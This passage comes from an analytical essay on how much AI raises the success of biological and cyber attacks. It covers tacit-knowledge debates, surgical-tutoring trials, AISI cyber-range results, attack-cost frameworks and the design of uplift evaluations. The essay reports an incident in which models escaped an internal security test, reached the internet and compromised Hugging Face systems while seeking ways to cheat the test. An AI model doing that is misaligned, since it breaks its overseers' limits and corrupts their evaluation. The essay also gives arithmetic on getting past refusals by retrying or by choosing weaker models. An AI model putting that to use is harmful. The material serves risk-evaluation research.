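Practising scientists also doubt that AI can replace hands-on skill. *Beyond the Desk* (Hou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 people who do physical work in laboratories or in the field, and one of the three obstacles it identifies is that AI could not match human tacit knowledge. Hou and colleagues add that unwritten knowledge is by definition absent from the text language models learn from. But one expert may have explained in a forum post what another never wrote down. The interviews also recorded opinions, mostly about specialised research, which is very different from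 a novice learning a standard technique.

### The case against

SecureBio published the most direct reply, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, in October 2026. Jia, Bostock and Mak draw on the essay contributors' combined laboratory experience of about 60 years. They argue that the term “tacit knowledge” groups easy skills with difficult ones, which makes the barrier look higher than it is. The table summarises their estimates of how long each skill takes to learn.

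| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that a lack of expert judgement hinders novices. But they hold that the simplest route to harm needs only foundational skills, so society should not rely on inexperience for its security. As evidence that these skills are common, they cite 131,500 American degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, the 7,500 students who enter an international competition in biological engineering each year, and teenagers who do experiments at home.

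Degree students have teachers, so the number of degrees doesn't show that people can learn alone. Active Site's trial is better evidence, because more than half of the novices without AI passed core task A with no instructor. Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be difficult, since people traditionally learn it from a mentor.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers local adaptation one of the main obstacles, and SecureBio's table also lists it, at months to years. Both sides therefore agree that it is hard, but they disagree about whether a harmful project requires it. Public evidence can't easily settle this disagreement, because the necessary details could help an attacker.

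In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post about the paper, they break tacit knowledge down into separate capabilities and ask whether an AI model can put useful guidance on each into words. They report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a demanding test case. They also cite a self-taught person who completed complex technical work using information from the internet.

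Their results suggest that people can put more of this knowledge into words than the term "tacit" implies. However, the conversations with the models do not show whether a novice could have followed the advice, and one success does not show how often people fail at the same task.

Brent and McKelvey also treat knowledge as no longer tacit once someone can express it, so by their definition a chatbot can never supply tacit knowledge. Whether AI can raise the quality of bench work is a separate question that depends on how much of the difficulty comes from things a chatbot can explain.

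Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, made a related argument to 80,000 Hours, citing SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Its questions are about why experiments have gone wrong, and they often include a photograph. Experts scored 22 percent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 45 percent in early 2025. Moulange takes this result as evidence against the claim that AI could never overcome the tacit knowledge barrier, though he grants that such a test can't easily cover physical handling.

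The result matters mainly for unwritten knowledge, and a high score doesn't mean that novices can use that knowledge. The AI group in Active Site's trial had access to o3 but completed the core sequence no more often than the internet group. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices, unlike experts, often can't ask precise questions or spot bad answers.

### Whether AI can teach a manual skill

Surgeons also learn by apprenticeship, and researchers have tested whether software can replace the teacher on surgical simulators. Hanna, Gad and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, pooled results from studies with 268 participants. On a seven-point scale of technical skill, participants taught by AI scored 0.2 points higher than those taught by experts. They rate the certainty of this result as low because it depends heavily on one study with a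 high risk of bias.

Shah, Mashayekhi and colleagues (2026) reviewed three randomised trials with 281 medical students in *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training*. They found no significant difference in technical skill between students taught by an AI tutor and those taught by a human expert. One trial favoured the AI tutor, one the human and one neither. They warn that this doesn't establish that the two are equally good.

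For someone with no access to an expert, the relevant comparison is between AI teaching and no teaching. *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* describes a trial that included both, in which 97 medical trainees practised removing simulated tumours. Real-time AI feedback raised their composite performance score by 0.27 compared with no real-time feedback, and by 0.33 compared with in-person teaching. Trainees taught in person therefore scored slightly lower than those who had no real-time feedback, which suggests that the score may have missed some of what experts teach. Blinded experts rated the trainees taught by AI and those taught in person similarly.

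These studies are evidence against the view that only people can teach manual skills. But the systems used detailed data from a simulator, and an ordinary chatbot has no comparable data at a laboratory bench.

A headset can provide some hands-on skill. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing*, built a headset-based system that monitors someone working in a cleanroom for making tiny devices, tracks which step they have reached and corrects mistakes as they happen. Novices with only a manual often failed to finish the procedures. Novices with the headset performed about as well as experienced users and, when making a thin film, got the thickness right on the first try.

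Lin and colleagues also used expert ratings to compare the system with general-purpose language models. But the novices without the headset had only a manual, so the gain over novices with videos or a chatbot could be smaller. The system also learned from recordings of experts doing the same steps, and such recordings may not exist for another task. Novices who succeed with step-by-step guidance may not have acquired the skill, although that may not matter to someone who needs to succeed only once.

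Demonstrations can help even without AI. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching a demonstration may convey careful handling better than text does. That would fit both groups' preference for YouTube in Active Site's trial. Before chatbots became common, Revill and Jefferson argued that information technology was partly eroding tacit knowledge. If so, the baseline without AI also rises over time, and some of what novices can now do is not uplift from AI.

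### The two views under the product rule

Suppose a novice has a 5 percent chance of completing the hands-on work and a 20 percent chance of completing everything else. The table shows the chance of overall success at three levels of hands-on skill.

| Quality of the hands-on step | Everything else at 0.2 | Everything else at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1% | 5% |
| 0.10 | 2% | 10% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 50% |

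If AI can't improve the hands-on step, the novice stays in the first row, and help on the other steps can't raise overall success above 5 percent. Reaching even that low ceiling would be a fivefold gain. If AI also raises success on the hands-on step from 5 to 10 percent, the ceiling doubles and the total gain can be tenfold.

AI doesn't have to teach every kind of tacit knowledge to produce a small improvement like this. Suppose the 0.05 is the product of three chances: 0.5 of getting the unwritten details right, 0.5 of having practised enough, and 0.2 of managing the parts that nobody can explain. An AI system that supplied all the unwritten details and nothing else would double the quality of the step. So premise 4 can be false even if AI never conveys anything that people can't put into words. The calculation assumes that a novice can use the details without more practice, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley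 would dispute.

The two sets of critics also disagree with the barrier view in different ways. Brent and McKelvey's argument implies that AI can move a novice down the table. Jia and colleagues argue that many people could reach a lower row without AI, at least for the simplest projects. If the hands-on step starts at 0.5, AI teaching can at most double it, but perfect help with everything else adds 40 percentage points instead of 4. If that is right, AI's help with information is more dangerous than the barrier view suggests, and attacks must be rare for some other reason, such as how few people want to carry them out.

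### An observation that would separate the views

Active Site's trial can't show which of these positions is right. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues suggests that both wrong advice and poor technique lowered the pass rates, and everyone whose bench work it assessed had AI help.

A better test would remove the wrong advice by giving every novice the same expert-checked instructions for two harmless procedures, one that works as written and one that people have to adapt to the laboratory. Some novices would work alone, some with a current AI system that could see the bench through a camera, and some with an experienced mentor. All of them could keep trying for several weeks.

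The researchers would need to count attempts as well as passes. Collins proposed that physicists report both when they publish a difficult measurement, so that others know how long to keep trying. In his invented example, a team needs about 165 runs to get its first success and around seven for each later one. If runs were independent, with one fixed chance of success up to the first success and another after it, experience would have made a run about 24 times as likely to succeed.

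If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Olvera are right, the mentored group should do much better than the other two, and AI should add little to the written instructions. If Brent and McKelvey are right, the AI group should come close to the mentored group on both procedures. Jia and colleagues' estimates imply that most people working alone would eventually pass the first procedure, but many would fail the second.

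Such a trial still could not show which of these skills a harmful project requires. Specialists with access to classified information would have to judge that, and they could probably publish little more than their conclusion.

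## Computer attacks in which a model performs every step

Attacking a computer network takes no manual skill. Almost all the work is reading, writing code and entering commands, which a language model can do itself. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls the environment for these attacks "digitally native". It contrasts them with biological and nuclear projects, which still need materials, equipment and facilities that a model can't supply.

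Premise 3, that an AI system helps with only some steps, is therefore weakest for these attacks. When a model performs every step, the quality of each step depends on the model, so the user's skill no longer matters much. Help with one step often adds the most percentage points to a skilled person's chance of success, but a model that performs every step adds more to a novice's. If the model succeeds 30 percent of the time, it adds about 30 points for a novice whose own chance is near zero, but only 10 for an expert who already succeeds 20 percent of the time.

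### Single tasks and cyber ranges

Most tests of a model's hacking ability are step-level tests called capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a small target and find a hidden piece of text. A *cyber range*, which simulates a whole network, is an end-to-end test. The model gets a goal and has to plan the attack, carry out each step and recover from its own mistakes.

UK AISI's range The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a small company network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Its second range, Cooling Tower, includes industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest single tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. But it finished The Last Ones in only six runs out of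 ten, and Cooling Tower in three.

The product rule can account for such a gap, since a quality of 0.984 at each of 32 steps gives a 60 percent chance of finishing. Models may also have trouble joining steps together. *CyScenarioBench*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence. Irregular concludes that tests of individual tasks alone underestimate the risk, although tests that miss these failures would normally overestimate it.

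### The results of 2026

| Range | Reported | Model | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | April | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| Cooling Tower | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
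| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The April result, reported in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, was the first time any model had finished The Last Ones. That network was weakly defended, and its designers had deliberately left a way through it. Zero Energy, the subject of AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), has stronger security and no deliberate way through. AISI spent five months building it, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

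The five hours in that headline is the time GPT-6.2 Astra took on its fastest run. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The table leaves out a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run, which an infrastructure fault cut short.

Three conditions limit what the December result shows about real attacks. UK AISI switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work. Automated security software was running, but no security staff were watching or responding. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models still had no login details but effectively started as attackers who were already inside.

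The twelve successes in twelve attempts are therefore evidence about the later steps, once the attacker has a foothold. In the next version of the range, UK AISI plans to test starts with and without a foothold separately, which would help show how hard the first step is.

The range also had no human participants, so it measured what the models can do, not uplift. For a novice the two differ little, because a novice's chance of breaking into a hardened network without the model is close to zero. For a skilled team the difference could be large, and Zorz notes that UK AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The institute calls these results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve on them.

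### Greater reliability or one hard step

GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, never finished Zero Energy, but its successors always did. A jump like this could come from slightly better performance at every step, as in the earlier calculation for 32 steps, or from a new ability to pass one step that had stopped every run.

The true success rates could be closer together than "never" and "always" suggest. Twelve successes in twelve runs could come from a true success rate as low as about 78 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but if it also had twelve runs, its true rate could have been as high as 22 percent. In a chain of 32 equally hard steps, going from 22 to 78 percent requires the chance of failing each step to fall about sixfold, from 4.6 to 0.8 percent, which is a large but believable improvement. If the true rates were 5 and 95 percent, that chance would have to fall more than fiftyfold,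 and the removal of one limiting step would be a more natural explanation.

Some evidence points to a limiting step. UK AISI reports that both Astra models did original security research, testing hypotheses and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. If one step of Zero Energy required such research, a model that couldn't do it would fail every time. Results on separate tasks fit this explanation. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra therefore solved dozens of problems that GPT-5.6 Sol did not, and one such problem in the range would have been enough to block a model that couldn't solve it.

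But the same research habits could also make a model more reliable everywhere, because a model that tests its ideas can recover from more of its mistakes. Third, GPT-5.6 Sol may have run out of time. Thesis9 notes that it might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts. GPT-6 Astra took 2.8 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra. If GPT-5.6 Sol took 2.8 times as long as GPT-6 Astra, it would need about 118 hours, and any shorter run would fail even if the model could do every step.

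Step-by-step data could help separate these explanations. The next table compares two imaginary chains of 32 steps, each with a 5 percent chance of success. In one, every step has a quality of 0.91. In the other, the twentieth step has a quality of 0.05 and the rest are certain to succeed.

| Share of runs that complete at least | Equally hard steps | One hard step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 39% | 100% |
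| 19 steps | 17% | 100% |
| 20 steps | 15% | 5% |
| 32 steps | 5% | 5% |

If GPT-5.6 Sol's runs ended at many different points, that would support the compounding explanation. If they all ended at the same point, that would suggest a limiting step, and researchers could then start the older model just beyond it to see whether it finished. Such a handover seems feasible, since RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model using another model's progress. To identify a time limit, researchers would also need to record how long each step took and whether the model was still advancing when the run ended. All of this is harder with Zero Energy because it has no planted route, so two runs may not share the same steps.

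For The Last Ones, UK AISI did publish averages. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average in April, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. If all the steps were equally hard, a model that finished three runs in ten would average about 18. Mythos Preview's higher average may mean that the hardest steps came fairly late, but ten runs are too few to rule out chance. The averages also don't show how often a model completes the whole attack, which is what matters most to an attacker. Mythos Preview averaged only six more steps than Opus 4.6, but it completed three runs in ten, while Opus 4.6 completed none.

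Knowing where a run stopped can also prevent wrong conclusions about a model's weaknesses. Claude Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower in April because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so the test gave little information about how well it could attack industrial equipment.

### Where AI would cut an attacker's costs

In Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) examine the cost of each step instead of its chance of success. They argue that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of steps that only well-funded attackers could previously afford. They compare their four-stage method to the way economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods. Their basket contains typical attacks.

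1. Choose representative attacks. They used more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in computer attacks, along with records of past incidents, to pick seven types.
2. Find the bottlenecks, meaning the phases that take the most time, money or expertise.
3. Build tests of whether a model makes those phases cheaper.
4. Combine the results into a score for how much the model reduces the cost of attacks.

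To check the second stage, ten security experts at Google estimated what it would cost a typical Google expert to repeat 13 major attacks without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues divided each attack into seven phases and called a phase a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10 percent of the total cost. By this definition, an attack can have several bottlenecks, though it usually has only one limiting step. A high-cost phase can also be almost certain to work, and a low-cost phase can be likely to fail.

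Preparing the tools for the attack took 36 percent of the resources on average and was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 cases. Gathering information about the target took 19 percent. The final phase, in which attackers use their access to steal or damage something, took 18 percent.

The cost of an attack is the sum of the costs of its phases, whereas its chance of success is the product of the chances at each phase. If AI made preparing tools free, the average attack would cost 64 percent as much as before, and an attacker with a fixed budget could afford about 1.6 times as many attacks. If gathering information also became free, the attacker could afford 2.2 times as many, and if only the final phase still cost anything, nearly six times as many. Help spread over many phases therefore has a much larger effect than help with only the most expensive one, and if a model can attempt every phase,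 there is no obvious phase at which the savings must stop.

The estimates are rough. One or two experts initially assessed each attack, and the average cost of the final phase falls from $525,000 to $16,500 when Rodriguez and colleagues leave out a single case. All 13 attacks were chosen for their exceptional impact or potential impact, so they are a poor guide to where ordinary attacks fail. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model Rodriguez and colleagues tested, solved 11 of 50 challenges, and later models have long surpassed that result. The method remains useful because it draws attention to phases that a capture-the-flag score can miss.

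### What may still limit real attacks

A model that can do every step in a range may still fail at steps the range leaves out. If it does, Premise 4 depends on those steps staying hard.

Active defenders are the most obvious omission. The April range did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so it could make detectable mistakes and try again. *AgentCyberRange*, a June 2026 benchmark, found that AI systems left warning signals when they faced defences. The systems it tested were also far from reliable end to end, though the December results have superseded that finding for at least one network. Suppose a model succeeds in 30 percent of its attempts and each failure has an even chance of leading the defenders to shut it out for good. By the earlier formula for retries that carry a penalty, an attacker who keeps trying until shut out would succeed 46 percent of the time, compared with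 almost always if defenders never shut it out.

Some defenders are less alert. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes authorised attacks on two organisations by human experts from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Only one organisation detected and contained the first intrusion, and the experts went on to gain extensive control at both. Two cases can't show what is typical, but they do show that an attack can succeed even when the target has a security team.

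Attackers also need access to a capable model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in tests of attempts to get around cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra refused each try 91.5 percent of the time, ten independent tries would have a 59 percent chance of getting at least one answer. But real tries are not independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. An attack with many steps would also need many answers, so refusals could become the limiting step for someone using the public version. Attackers can avoid these refusals by choosing a weaker model with fewer safeguards.

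Gaining access to the target is a separate step. UK AISI gave the models a foothold deliberately in its earlier ranges and accidentally in Zero Energy. CSIS recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from an internal security test, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, while looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. The incident shows that models can break into real networks, but a success rate can't be estimated from one success.

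Finally, an attacker needs more than a break-in to make a profit or cause a disaster. The models in Zero Energy only had to gain control of one part of the network. A criminal would also have to find something worth stealing or persuade the victim to pay, and then collect the money without being caught. Google DeepMind's cost estimates include the work of the final phase but not the chance that a victim refuses to pay. An attacker who wants to cause physical damage may need to understand particular machinery, and backups or manual controls may limit the harm. A model may help with some of this work, but Zero Energy did not test whether it can.

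Reports from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggest that AI is already increasing the number of attacks more than their sophistication. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that by early November 2026 officials had seen a surge in newly discovered software flaws but no matching rise in attackers' use of them. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that attackers were using cheap open models or illegal resellers. The two reports are compatible if AI-assisted attacks partly replaced attacks people would have carried out anyway. If the AI-assisted attacks were additional, expected harm could rise even if each attack were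 no more likely to succeed.

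## What an uplift evaluation should measure

An evaluation before release can measure how AI help changes the chance that an attempted attack succeeds, but not how many people will attempt one. A test of one step can give the proportional gain in that chance, but the absolute gain also depends on R, the product of the qualities of all the other steps. Six requirements follow from this and from the ways steps interact.

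| Requirement | Reason | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Name the actor and the baseline | The same help is worth different amounts to different people | Each further kind of actor needs more participants |
| Measure every step without AI | A step's baseline quality limits the gain to 1/q | Evaluators spend money on steps where they expect no effect |
| Find the limiting step | Help there can raise overall success the most | Participants need time to retry, or the test may identify the wrong step |
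| Report both gains | A fivefold rise can be less than a tenth of a percentage point | The absolute gain depends on steps that nobody can safely test |
| Test help on several steps together | Small gains multiply, and freed time can improve other steps | The same people must work through the whole chain |
| Repeat when models improve | A slightly better model may pass a step that stopped the last one | A long trial may finish after newer models have come out |

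### The actor and the baseline

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which adapts rules from fields such as medicine and economics, recommends stating every finding in a fixed form that includes the people and the task, their AI access, the effect size with its confidence interval, the comparison and the study period. For the home baker, a finding might be that one weekend with a particular assistant raised the share of beginners who made a sound sponge by 12 percentage points (interval 3 to 21), compared with cookbooks and a search engine. "AI helps people bake" omits which people were studied, what the assistant was compared with and how much it helped.

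Evaluators can't test terrorists, so they have to decide which of a terrorist's traits matter and find volunteers who share them. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn that practical constraints may lead companies to test their own employees, who may have more technical skill than many of the people the company is worried about. Under the 1/q limit, an employee who already passes a step 80 percent of the time can improve by a factor of at most 1.25, while a novice who passes it 10 percent of the time could improve tenfold.

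Recruiting participants who fit a definition takes a lot of work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study of planning for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse. For most of these fields, participants had to have taken at least one relevant college course but not completed a degree in the subject. Amazon invited more than 7,000 people, of whom more than 2,000 registered and 527 ended up in the study.

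### Scoring each stage and the whole

Participants in Amazon's study wrote plans that nobody carried out. Experts who did not know which plans had AI help scored each stage for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, and estimated the chance that the whole plan would work. The study therefore has scores for both the individual stages and the whole of each plan, although all of them are expert judgements.

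One group planned with only the internet, and a second had the AI model from the start. A third planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second day. This design separates help with writing a plan from help with improving one. But no group revised its plans without the model, so some of the third group's improvement could have come from having more time.

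Gupta and colleagues count uplift as "material" if at least one score rises by a tenth of its scale or more. The rise must also be statistically significant for both new and revised plans, after correcting for the number of comparisons. Only one of the four fields met this test. The company then added safeguards, repeated the study's tests and found that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

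The same study shows why rating a model's answers is a poor substitute for a comparison. Depending on the field, experts rated 19 to 69 percent of the model's assistance as at least as good as an expert's teaching, above the study's 10 percent mark in all four fields. An evaluator who looked only at those ratings would have raised concerns about every field.

Amazon's rule for material uplift uses absolute gains, so it can miss small gains across several stages that multiply into a large proportional gain overall. Suppose AI raises the chance of passing each of five stages from 30 to 39 percent. No stage gains the ten points the rule requires, but the chance of passing all five rises from 0.24 to 0.90 percent, a factor of 3.7. The rule also covers the experts' estimates for the whole plan, but with the same ten-point minimum it would still miss this improvement, because the chance of passing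 the whole chain rises by less than one point. A rise from 85 to 95 percent at a single stage would count, although it multiplies overall success by only 1.12. The rule would catch the first case if it also counted a large enough proportional gain for the whole chain.

### Step-level tests and end-to-end tests

Suppose a trial has two groups of 75 people, about the size of Active Site's laboratory trial, and everyone attempts a whole chain. Four people succeed without AI and eight with it, roughly 5 and 10 percent, so the success rate is twice as high with AI. But if AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, 37 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from about 0.6 to 6.4, so the trial is consistent with AI making success anywhere from a third less likely to six times as likely.

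Describing this trial's result as "no significant difference" would be accurate but misleading. For this reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting effect sizes with intervals and describing the strength of the evidence as a matter of degree, instead of sorting results into significant and non-significant.

A step-level test can detect the same help with far fewer people. Suppose all of the improvement comes from one step, where AI raises the success rate from 40 to 80 percent, and that people pass the rest of the chain 12.5 percent of the time. The table gives the number of people needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, using a two-sided test at the 5 percent level.

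| | Test of the one step | Test of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| Success without AI | 40% | 5% |
| Success with AI | 80% | 10% |
| Proportional gain | 2 | 2 |
| People needed in each group | 23 | 435 |

Testing the whole chain takes nearly 20 times as many people, each working for longer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends requiring a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new claims about AI, which would raise the 435 to about 740.

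*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* suggests at least 100 people in the AI group as a starting point for detecting successes that occur about 1 percent of the time. That minimum is low, because the chance of seeing at least one such success among 100 people is 63 percent, and raising it to 95 percent takes about 300 people. A single success also wouldn't show uplift, because someone in the internet group might have succeeded too.

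But the step-level test does not measure the 12.5 percent chance of passing the rest of the chain. If that chance were only one in a thousand, the test would give the same result, but overall success would rise only from 0.04 to 0.08 percent. The test also would not show whether people spend the time they save on other steps, or whether they can use the result of one step in the next.

As a compromise, an evaluator could have the same people attempt the whole chain and record how far each gets, as Active Site did. To get enough data on the late steps, the evaluator could also start some participants halfway, with a correct version of the earlier work. Some of these participants could not have got that far by themselves, so the group would probably do worse at the late steps than people who had passed the early ones. Comparing the two groups would show how strongly skill at the early steps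 predicts skill at the late ones, which Mueller and Bunn could not measure.

### Scoring by critical failures

When participants write plans instead of carrying them out, the grading method can affect the result as much as the number of participants does. If graders give equal marks for each part, a plan with nine of its ten necessary parts right scores 90 percent, even if the mistake in the tenth would make the whole project fail.

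Under *critical-failure scoring*, graders fail a plan if they find even one fatal error, just as one failed O-ring seal was enough to destroy Challenger. This is an O-ring score in which each part gets a 1 if it contains no fatal error and a 0 if it does, and the plan's score is the product of these marks.

The average number of fatal errors per plan is also informative. If errors are independent and could occur in many places, the share of plans without any is about e^(−λ), where λ is that average. Halving the average from four to two raises this share from 1.8 to 13.5 percent, a more than sevenfold increase that an average score could easily hide.

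This way of scoring has drawbacks. Most novices' plans would fail with or without AI, so the evaluator would again have too few successes to compare. That is a reason to report the number of fatal errors as well. Graders may disagree about which errors are fatal. The method can also be too strict, because someone carrying out the plan might notice the error and try again.

### The 2.53-fold result for Claude Opus 4

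A result Anthropic reported in May 2025 shows how much depends on the scoring. In a trial of planning to acquire biological weapons, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet. The internet group averaged 25 percent, so the AI group averaged about 63 percent. Anthropic has since replaced the model several times, so the figure is now mainly useful as an example.

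Anthropic set a fivefold gain as the level that would mean "significant additional risk". As Ho and Berg point out, five times 25 percent is 125 percent, and the company did not say whether scores could exceed 100 percent. If they could not, the 1/q limit means that even perfect help would have produced only a fourfold gain, which is below the threshold.

The score is a mark on a written plan, not the probability that the plan is right, so its 2.53-fold rise doesn't show how much the chance of overall success rose. If the score were that probability, and help with planning had no effect on the other steps, the chance of overall success would also have risen 2.53-fold. Suppose instead that the plan had five necessary parts, that each part's chance of being right equaled the average score, and that errors were independent. The chance of getting every part right would then have risen from 0.1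 to 10 percent, about a hundredfold. But if the model always got one necessary part wrong and people always copied the mistake, no plan in the AI group would have worked, whatever its average score. Without scores for each part, a 2.53-fold rise is compatible with both of these last two cases.

The ratio also covers only planning, not laboratory work. Anthropic wrote at the time that its best estimates of real-world uplift relied on a probabilistic model, and that it had funded longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill.

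### What Epoch AI found in company tests

In a June 2025 critique for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Ho and Berg examined what eight AI companies had published about biological risk. They found no information from four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek). At the others, a large share of the tests were benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions graded automatically. Benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's.

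Models were already close to full marks on nearly all the public benchmarks. Ho and Berg argue that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, whereas a high score is ambiguous. The product rule supports this if the questions cover a necessary step. A model with no more information than the user can't improve that step by much, and even one with complete information about it may not improve the others.

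A benchmark can also test help that nobody needs. In one set of questions, the model has to find errors that the designers inserted into published laboratory protocols. But a real actor could look up the correct protocol, so the baseline quality of that step may already be close to 1. The benchmark can't show this, because it doesn't include people who attempt the task with a real actor's sources but without AI.

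Ho and Berg's other main complaint was that company tests hardly covered physical skill or access to laboratories. Active Site's trial has since partly covered physical skill. Ho and Berg foresaw that such trials would not be conclusive, because a ready-made laboratory can inflate the uplift and a short trial can hide it.

Despite these criticisms, they thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the evidence could not rule out a serious risk. A company may therefore be right to act even when its tests are weak. Whether it should depends on how burdensome the safeguards are and how bad a mistake would be.

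### The "distance to harm" proposal

A 2026 proposal published by CSIS would replace the question of whether a model can do an impressive task with the question of how much closer it brings a particular actor to a particular harm. Its author, Carter Musheno, compares the harm to a gate and the actor's resources to a ladder. A state or an expert starts with many of the rungs in place, and AI can add some of those that are missing. Musheno proposes that evaluators measure six things:

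1. the harmful outcome, and the point at which it becomes feasible;
2. the actor, and what that actor already has;
3. the bottleneck that the model removes or weakens;
4. the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or the expertise required;
5. the human work and physical constraints that remain;
6. whether the same ability also helps defenders.

Most of these correspond to something in the product rule. The second is the set of baseline qualities, and the third is the limiting step. The fourth includes reliability, which is the chance of success, as well as speed and scale, which affect how many attempts an actor can make. The fifth largely determines R. The sixth is a useful addition, since a model that helps an attacker could also lower the attacker's step qualities by helping defenders.

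The ladder is a less reliable guide to how these measures combine. Under the product rule, the value of making a step easier depends on how hard it was and on the quality of the other steps. The ladder instead suggests adding up the steps that AI makes easier, because each rung brings the climber one step closer. The chance of success can also rise tenfold and still be low, whereas the gate suggests that an outcome is either feasible or not. The proposal contains no trial or calculation, so evaluators would have to decide how to weigh the six measures.

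Musheno recommends tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. That would answer the complaint that companies concentrate on lone novices, but each kind of actor would need a separate trial. With two groups of 435 people per trial, as in the example above, the four trials would need nearly 3,500 participants.

### When to repeat the evaluation

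Musheno also recommends recurring evaluations, and Ho and Berg suggest that companies could run laboratory trials at regular intervals, such as every six months. A company that releases models more often than that would still release some without a trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges that AI changes too fast for the usual timetable of an experiment, and that its 33 guidelines may be too demanding for some research teams.

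Evaluators can reduce the cost by running step-level tests on every model and repeating the long trial only when a model improves at a step that had been limiting. If an earlier trial measured the other steps, they can multiply the new figure for that step by the existing figures for the rest. This approach would miss small improvements spread over many steps, which can add up to a large gain in a long chain. It would also miss changes in how people work, such as handing several steps to the model at once, so a company could not put off the long trial indefinitely.

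Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company fully assesses each new frontier model from Google DeepMind before first releasing it outside the company, apart from some low-risk releases. It repeats the assessment for a later version if that version has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the case for accepting the risk. It also sets "alert thresholds" below the critical level, so that a model should trigger a warning before it becomes dangerous.

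### What the company thresholds measure

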